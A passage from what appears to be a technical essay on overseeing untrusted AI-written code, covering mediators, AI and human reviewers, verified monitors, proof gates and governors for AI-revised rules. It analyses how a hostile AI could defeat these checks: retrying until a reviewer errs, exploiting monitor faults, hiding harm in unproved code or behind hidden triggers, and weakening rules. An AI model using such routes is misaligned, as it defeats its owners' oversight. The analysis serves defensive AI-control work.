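| Correlatability | The mediator can group effects into operations and put them in order | Each driver command is one operation, but a file system mixes block writes from several operations without labels |
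| Completeness | Every change visible from outside passes through the mediator | The driver must not share writable memory with the kernel |
| Outcome enumerability | People can list every possible result in advance | A write succeeds, fails or stops partway |
| Explicit durability | Making data survive a crash is a separate command | "Success" means that the data reached the device, and a further command makes it permanent |

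The first three conditions depend on the level at which the mediator works. If it receives only disk blocks, it has to infer which file operation each write belongs to, which would require reproducing much of the file system. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend placing the mediator at the level that the specification describes, which for a file system is the level of commands such as "create this folder". The mediator would then have to keep its own record of every name and a short fingerprint of every file, which is possible but resource-intensive. Engineers can arrange the last three conditions at any level.

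The same test is useful for other software. In the payment service, for example, a signed and numbered request specifies its operation and includes the information the core needs to check it. An AI agent that types commands into a general-purpose terminal is a much worse candidate because one command can start a program that does almost anything.

### Reviewers that judge

A mediator can compare two block numbers, but no such comparison can determine whether an email is tactful or a new web page is what the customer wanted. For those, the monitor has to be a person or a language model that can make a judgement. The best measurements of how often such judgements are wrong come from code review, in which a reviewer reads a proposed change to a program, called a patch, before it takes effect.

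*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but according to stricter tests and a later recheck, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The reviewers could read the code, run it and write their own tests, and each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort.

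| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct patch, was much rarer. It happened in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%, across all models and levels of effort. A review by Opus cost about 9 cents on average, and one by Haiku less than half a cent.

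By Shen and colleagues' count, the stricter tests reject about 17% of Django patches that pass the ordinary ones. Suppose a reviewer accepts 45% of wrong patches and 91% of correct ones. Of the patches it accepts, the share that is wrong would be

(0.17 × 0.45) / (0.17 × 0.45 + 0.83 × 0.91) ≈ 9%

The reviewer would roughly halve the share of wrong patches for a few cents per patch. That makes it well worth using, but it is far too weak a safeguard against irreversible effects.

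The real error rate could be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the task description may not have required what the stricter test checks, so accepting them may have been reasonable. It could also be higher, because the agents that wrote these patches were trying to fix the problem, and a hostile author would choose mistakes that are harder to see.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *CR-Bench-v2*. They traced 174 known bugs back to the changes that introduced them and asked AI reviewers to comment on those changes. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way, so helpful comments are poor evidence that a reviewer catches serious mistakes. GPT-5.2 found 46% of the severe bugs and 27% of the medium ones. Newer models would probably score higher. Pereira and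 colleagues conclude that such systems should assist human reviewers and not decide alone which changes to accept.

Human reviewers miss a lot too. The projects in *CR-Bench-v2* had accepted all 174 changes, so anyone who reviewed one had missed its bug. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an experiment in which developers often overlooked a well-known, easily detectable vulnerability. When the researchers told other developers that the change contained a vulnerability, many found it. *Less is More* (2022), an experiment with 150 participants, also found that instructions to look for security problems significantly affected whether reviewers detected them. Asking a reviewer a specific question, such as whether the code can send data anywhere new, is therefore likely to work better than asking whether the code looks right.

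People also have limited time. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent reviewing each change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. An owner may therefore have people audit only a random sample. If they check a fraction s of all actions and recognise a harmful one with probability d, they catch any particular harmful action with probability

s × d

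If auditors check 5% of actions and have a 50% chance of recognising a harmful one when they see it, their chance of catching any particular harmful action is 2.5%. An audit can reveal a recurring fault, because each repetition gives the auditors another chance, but it offers almost no protection against a single disastrous action. The owner can improve the odds by having people check every action of the most dangerous kinds and a sample of the rest. A program outside the untrusted code should pick the sample.

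### Proving the monitor correct

A monitor that checks a rule is a program too, and a bug in it may let through what it should stop. But the monitor is usually small, and its rule already serves as a specification, so it is well suited to proof.

Engineers at NASA write monitors for experimental aircraft in a language called Copilot, which translates them into C. A Copilot monitor for a thermostat, for example, averages the last five temperature readings, calls `heaton` when the average is below 18 degrees, and calls `heatoff` when it is above 21. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, which proves that the C program behaves the same as the Copilot monitor. For every input and at every step, both must call the same functions with the same values.

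CopilotVerifier's proof resembles the use of a loop invariant. It shows that the state of the C program matches the state of the Copilot monitor at the start, and that if they match before a step, they match after it. An SMT solver checks the resulting formulas. The work exposed several bugs in Copilot's translator. In one, the C version of the sign function returned 1 for zero, while Copilot's definition gives 0.

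NASA has flown monitors checked in this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The project took just under a year, partly because Scott and colleagues accepted a larger trusted base. They trust the C compiler Clang, a formal description of its intermediate code, and the functions that respond when the monitor raises an alarm. They also turn off the compiler's optimisations for the proof, so a user who turns them back on has to trust that Clang optimises correctly.

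CopilotVerifier does not show that the rule itself is right. *Tether* (2026), a system for monitoring AI agents, addresses part of this problem. The user writes a detailed policy and names a state that must never occur. A language model then tries to prove in Lean, by induction on the trace, that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can lead to that state. If the attempt fails, the system searches for a sequence that does, which would show the user what is wrong with the policy. The search is limited, so it may end without an answer.

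Monitoring several agents at once is harder because no single agent has a complete record of what the others have done. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026), a rule for one agent's decision can refer to the earlier events visible to that agent. A Lean proof shows that the monitor evaluates these rules correctly.

Testing gives less assurance, even when thorough. Ferrando compared the monitor for the order of events with a separately written program on all 1,554 sequences of up to four steps, and the two always gave the same result. But the rule about approvals depends on events up to six steps back, so Ferrando had to test longer histories separately and could try only some of them.

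A proof about the monitor does not establish Ferrando's first condition, so the owner also needs a sandbox that blocks every way of bypassing the monitor.

### Letting an AI revise the rules

The rules a monitor checks go out of date. A hospital's monitor might check that nurses record a response to at least 90% of low-oxygen alarms within a set time. After a change in staffing or equipment, it may report violations constantly, without showing whether the care or the rule is at fault. An AI could propose a better rule from recent data, but it could also end the violations by making the rule so weak that nothing breaks it.

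*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) proposes treating the AI as an untrusted source of suggested changes to a rule. The designer marks the parts of the rule that no revision may change, in this case the requirement that every critical alarm get a recorded response, and sets limits for the rest, such as the longest permitted delay. A separate program, the governor, rejects any proposal outside those limits. It then tests the remaining candidate on data that arrives after the AI has made its choice, and adopts it only if the data support the change. The old rule stays in force during the test, and alarms that began under it are still judged by it even if the new rule is adopted.

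Even with these protections, a good average can hide a serious failure. If a share w of alarms is critical, the overall success rate is

w × (rate for critical alarms) + (1 − w) × (rate for other alarms)

In one of Lanotte's simulations, a tenth of the alarms were critical. Staff responded in time to about 60% of those and 99% of the others, or about 95% overall (0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.99). The AI had proposed extending the time limit from three units to eight. A governor that checked only the overall rate adopted this change after 3,321 alarms, because 95% is above the required 90%. When the governor also required 90% for critical alarms, it never adopted the change.

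In a more extreme simulation, every response to a critical alarm failed. When critical alarms made up at most 5% of the total, the simpler governor accepted the new rule in all 200 runs at each setting, and the stricter one never accepted it. In all of these tests, a non-hostile AI tried to improve the overall rate without data on critical alarms as a group.

The stricter test is slow when critical events are rare. With Lanotte's method, the governor needs 928 critical alarms without a failure to establish a 90% success rate. If one alarm in a hundred is critical, that takes about 92,800 alarms.

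Lanotte also points out that the evidence covers only the alarms in the test. Two systems can produce identical data until the governor adopts the rule and then behave differently, so a forecast requires assuming that conditions stay the same. That assumption may be reasonable for a hospital ward, but it is much less safe when the monitored program comes from an untrusted model. People should themselves approve each change to rules that guard against irreversible harm.

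## What the combination guarantees

Suppose a proof gate has admitted the payment service's core, and the shell can affect the outside world only through a mediator. If the gate's four premises hold and the mediator works, every change to a balance meets the core's specification and every effect of the shell obeys the mediator's rules, whatever the author intended. For harm that the rules permit, the owner has only reviewers and alarms, which miss some of it. Repeated attempts by an author affect these two kinds of protection very differently.

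### Repeated attempts against a fallible reviewer

Suppose a reviewer wrongly admits a harmful program with probability a. If its errors are independent, it rejects all of k harmful programs with probability (1 − a)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

With a = 5%, this is 40% for ten programs and 92% for fifty. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) give these figures for controllers, the programs that steer machines such as robots. They point out that this can happen without malice, because AI systems routinely try again after a rejection.

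If the reviewer makes the same mistake on all k programs or on none, the chance of at least one mistake stays at 5%. If its mistakes never coincide, the chance is k × a, or 50% for ten programs. An owner who doesn't know how the mistakes are related has to assume this worst case.

Banning authors after repeated rejections limits the damage. If the owner bans an author at the third rejection, the chance that a harmful program gets through before the ban is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, however many the author has prepared. But the AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested also rejected about 9% of correct patches. At that rate, an author who submitted only correct patches would be banned after about 33 of them on average.

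Retries are also least trustworthy on hard tasks. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the reviewer accepts correct programs with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of correct programs (t) and 5% of wrong ones (f). If the model succeeds half the time, about 5% of accepted programs are wrong, but if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 85% are. More attempts make it more likely that the reviewer accepts something, but they don't lower this share, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that when wrong acceptances count against the result, extra attempts soon bring little benefit and can make the result worse overall.

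A stronger model can make a fixed set of tests less reliable. In Iyengar's data, the original tests of a programming benchmark passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. An owner who changes the model therefore has to measure again how often the tests pass wrong programs.

### Approving a set in advance

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose that the gate work out a set of safe actions without relying on anything the AI claims. The gate carries out an action the AI proposes only if it is in the set, and otherwise hands control to a separately certified fallback, such as an emergency brake. The AI must have no other way to act.

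Wan and colleagues prove that, when the AI is as hostile and well informed as possible, the chance that an unsafe proposal gets through is exactly the chance that the set contains at least one unsafe action. An unsafe proposal can pass only if it is in the set, and if the set contains one, such an AI will choose it. This chance stays the same however many attempts the AI makes.

For example, a warehouse cart's sensors might show that a wall is between 4 and 6 metres away. The gate then approves only moves of less than 4 metres, because those are safe at every distance in the range. Over a whole run, the probability of an accident is at most

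Γ + Σεₜ + η

- Γ is the chance that the true distance is ever outside the range the sensors give.
- εₜ is the chance that at step t the gate's own calculation approves a move that is not safe for the whole range, for instance because it tests moves by random simulation. Σ means the sum over all steps.
- η is the chance that the design itself is wrong, for instance because the brake can't stop the cart in time.

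An accident requires at least one of these failures, so the sum is an upper limit on the probability of an accident even if the failures are related. In a made-up example where Γ is 0.1%, η is 0.05% and εₜ is 0.001% at each of 1,000 steps, the limit is 1.15%. If the gate instead uses a fixed calculation that can approve only moves that are safe for the whole range, every εₜ is zero and the limit falls to 0.15%.

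The limit holds even if someone swaps the AI for a hostile one halfway through the run. But the limit would no longer hold under a rule that skips the check whenever the AI reports high confidence, because a hostile AI would always report high confidence.

### From controllers to code

A program is easier to check than a moving cart in one respect, because the gate has its complete text and doesn't have to estimate anything about it. The three terms correspond roughly to the following failures:

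| Term | Proof gate | Mediator for a running shell |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | None, because the gate has the whole program | The mediator's records differ from the facts, such as whether a payment went through |
| Σεₜ | Zero, because the checker follows fixed rules | Zero for a fixed rule, but not for an AI reviewer |
| η | A wrong specification, an unsound checker or a faulty compiler | A wrong rule, a bug in the mediator or a way around it |

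For a proof gate, the approved set is every program for which the checker would accept a proof, and nobody has to list them. If the checker is sound, none of these programs breaks the specification, so *a* in the retry formula is zero and the result is zero for any *k*. A million failed attempts would use computing time but would not let through a program that breaks the specification.

More attempts do give the author more chances to find a hole in the checker or the specification. Suppose there is a hole with probability q, and each attempt finds an existing hole with probability h, independently of the others. The chance that the author gets through is then

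q × (1 − (1 − h)ᵏ)

The next table compares this gate with the reviewer who admits 5% of harmful programs. Its figures are invented, with q = 1% and h = 5%.

| Attempts | Reviewer | Proof gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.40% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.92% |
| No limit | 100% | 1% |

The risk from the reviewer grows towards certainty, while the risk from the gate never exceeds the chance that a hole exists. The owner should assume that a capable author will find any hole and can exploit it every time until someone repairs it, as with the Collatz bug in Lean. After the repair, though, the owner can recheck every program the gate has admitted, whereas correcting one mistake by the reviewer does little to prevent the next.

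The value of q is also a judgement rather than a measured frequency, because nobody can sample a thousand specifications like this one and count the faulty ones.

### Situations that look the same

No gate can respond correctly to a difference it can't observe. Wan and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Let a be the chance that the gate approves it in the dangerous situation, and b the chance that the gate refuses it in the safe one. Let d measure how well the gate's observations separate the two situations. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any observable event in the two situations, so it is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart. Then

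a + b + d ≥ 1

In the safe situation, the gate approves the action with probability 1 − b. Its decision depends only on what it observes, so its chance of approval in the dangerous situation can be at most d lower than in the safe one. Therefore a is at least 1 − b − d.

Suppose Anna's phone signs a payment of 100 to Carl. She may owe him the money, or he may have tricked her into paying for goods that don't exist. If the monitor receives the same data in both cases, d is 0, and a monitor that approves 95% of the genuine payments also approves at least 95% of the fraudulent ones. If fraud more often involves a new account, d might be 0.3, but the monitor would still approve at least 65% of the fraudulent payments. A better algorithm can't lower that minimum using the same data.

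Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe without resolving the ambiguity. In the payment service, they could look like this:

- The owner designs the service so that the dangerous situation can't arise, for example by allowing payments only to shops it has vetted.
- The monitor approves only what is acceptable in both cases, such as holding the money for a week so that Anna can cancel.
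- The monitor passes the payment to a fallback, such as an employee who phones Anna and may learn something the monitor couldn't see.

The same limit applies to a reviewer who sees only a program's test results, since a program with a hidden trigger can pass exactly the same tests as one without. A proof gate avoids this limit because it checks the program itself, but it still can't show whether Carl is lying.

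### When two layers multiply

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives the chance that both fail only if their failures are independent. Engineers had to consider whether this was true at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers aimed for at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The backup doesn't depend on software and is so simple that it may have no design faults.

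Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why two complex systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands don't fail together once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that defeats one system is more likely to defeat the other. But if one system is simple enough to be perfect, the calculation changes. Let p₁ be the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand, and p₂ the chance that the simple one has any fault. Whether the simple system has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so both fail with probability at most p₁ × p₂. The assessors then add C, for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a wrong safety requirement:

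C + p₁ × p₂

If p₁ and p₂ are both one in 1,000, their product is one in a million. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, ten times that product. Most of the estimated risk may therefore come from a shared misunderstanding of what safety requires, even in a well-designed system.

They extend the argument to a complex program with a simple, formally verified monitor, a design close to that of the payment service. However, they assume that demands arrive at random. A hostile author who knows of a fault in the monitor can make the shell misbehave in a way the monitor misses. The shell's failure rate, p₁, is then effectively 1, so the limit becomes C + p₂ and the shell's good record in ordinary use no longer reduces the risk.

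### The payment service in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. They describe one year in which an untrusted model's shell runs beside the verified core.

| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The checker accepted an invalid proof, with serious results | 0.01% |
| The core's specification permits a serious harm that occurs | 0.5% |
| The compiler, operating system or hardware breaks the core's guarantee | 0.1% |
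| The shell gets around the barrier to the core | 0.4% |
| The shell does harm that the rules permit, and the monitor misses it | 20% × 30% = 6% |

In the last row, the shell has a 20% chance of doing such harm, for example by leaking balances it is allowed to display, and the monitor has a 30% chance of then missing it. The total is at most 7.01%, and the last row accounts for about 86% of it. A perfect checker would reduce the total only to 7.00%, while halving the monitor's miss rate would reduce it to 4.01%.

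The shell dominates the total risk partly because the proof has removed most of the other risk. If the first two rows were replaced by an unproved core with a 10% chance of a serious fault, the total would be 16.5%.

The size of the losses also matters. The first four rows add up to 1.01%, about a sixth of the last row. If losing customers' money costs more than six times as much as leaking their balances, the core still has the larger expected loss, and the owner should work on its specification first.

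If the shell's author is hostile, the 20% becomes 100%, and the risk in the last row rises to 30% for a single attempt. Over ten attempts, it rises to 97% if the monitor's errors are independent. If the owner shuts down the shell at the first alarm, the risk stays at 30%.

### An author who avoids the proof

A hostile author could put the harm in code that the proof doesn't cover. Honest mistakes tend to be there too, as were most of the vulnerabilities that Kobeissi found. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the problems found in CompCert were in its verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which prints the machine instructions.

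The proof still limits what harm is possible, though the critic is right about where it will occur. The shell's author may be able to leak a balance but can't change one. The owner also knows which part to monitor and can restrict what that part can do.

Moon and Varshney show how much depends on that number. In PocketFlow, the small agent framework they verified, an AI has only four types of action. It can read files in only one folder, use only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps. If one of the listed tools were a command line that runs anything, the proof would still be valid but would guarantee almost nothing.

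This reply doesn't cover harm caused by the text a program displays. A shell that is allowed to show text to customers can mislead them, so Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their guarantee.

### Errors that go together

Using several safeguards helps less if one model writes the code, the specification and the review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the author, it catches hardly any mistakes that the author missed.

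Iyengar's measurements of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems support this concern. In a third of cases, at least six judges accepted the same wrong answer. The judges accepted 51% of wrong answers on average, so if they had erred independently at that rate, six or more would have accepted the same answer in only about 15% of cases. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one slightly increased the share of wrong answers accepted, to 53%. On a set of science questions, it reduced that share by a quarter. More judges therefore help only when most of them can recognise the mistake.

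Using different models helps somewhat, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by an AI. Two reviews by that AI found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

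A proof gate removes part of this problem because the checker is not a language model and doesn't have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. The specification is the remaining weak point. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had a model specify a program that finds the last position in a list where an element is smaller than the one before it, or returns −1 if there is none. Of 30 attempts, 8 contained the same mistake, which allowed −1 for every list, and only 5 were correct, so a vote among the attempts would have chosen the faulty version.

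Dai and colleagues therefore make the model write each specification in two specially built languages with different structures, and accept it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On one benchmark, the accepted specifications that permitted all the correct outputs rejected 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative method. However, the same model still interprets the request both times.

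Moon and Varshney used another kind of separation: the model that writes the safety properties never sees the code. When they removed this barrier in one test, the model left a field of the specification empty. The safety rule about that field was then true only because it had nothing to apply to. Dafny proved the rule, and the specification passed all three of the project's checks. A person who asked what the rule would block could have noticed the problem, so the owner should at least review the properties that protect against the worst harms.

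### When refusals are the problem

A system that refuses everything meets these safety guarantees but is useless. A fallible reviewer's refusals can also make a system less useful. In one of Iyengar's examples, a coding agent had one attempt at each of a set of software problems. It solved 32.5% without a reviewer, but only 25.1% when an AI reviewer could reject its patches, because the reviewer rejected some correct ones.

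Letting the agent retry recovers some of that loss, but also gives wrong patches more chances to pass. Retries at a proof gate with a sound checker don't have this drawback, and better models need fewer retries.

The combination does not guarantee that a hostile AI will deliver any code. Hu and colleagues say that a system with a mediator needs deadlines, limits on the number of proposals, or a fallback. In the framework that Wan and colleagues use, a worse AI causes the fallback to be used more often but does not raise the limit on the risk.

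However, the fallback has to be safe even when a false alarm triggers it. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls in 1997. The aircraft was rolling so fast that a monitor classified the readings as faulty and triggered an automatic reset. The reset temporarily blanked the main instruments when the pilots most needed them. The monitor had correctly applied a rule that was wrong for that situation.

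Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the harm from false alarms to the harm from missed failures when they calculate a system's risk. For the payment service, delaying one suspicious payment usually does little harm, but freezing every account could leave customers unable to buy food. The owner can keep the previous version of the shell ready, so that rejecting a new one leaves customers with the old pages and a working service.
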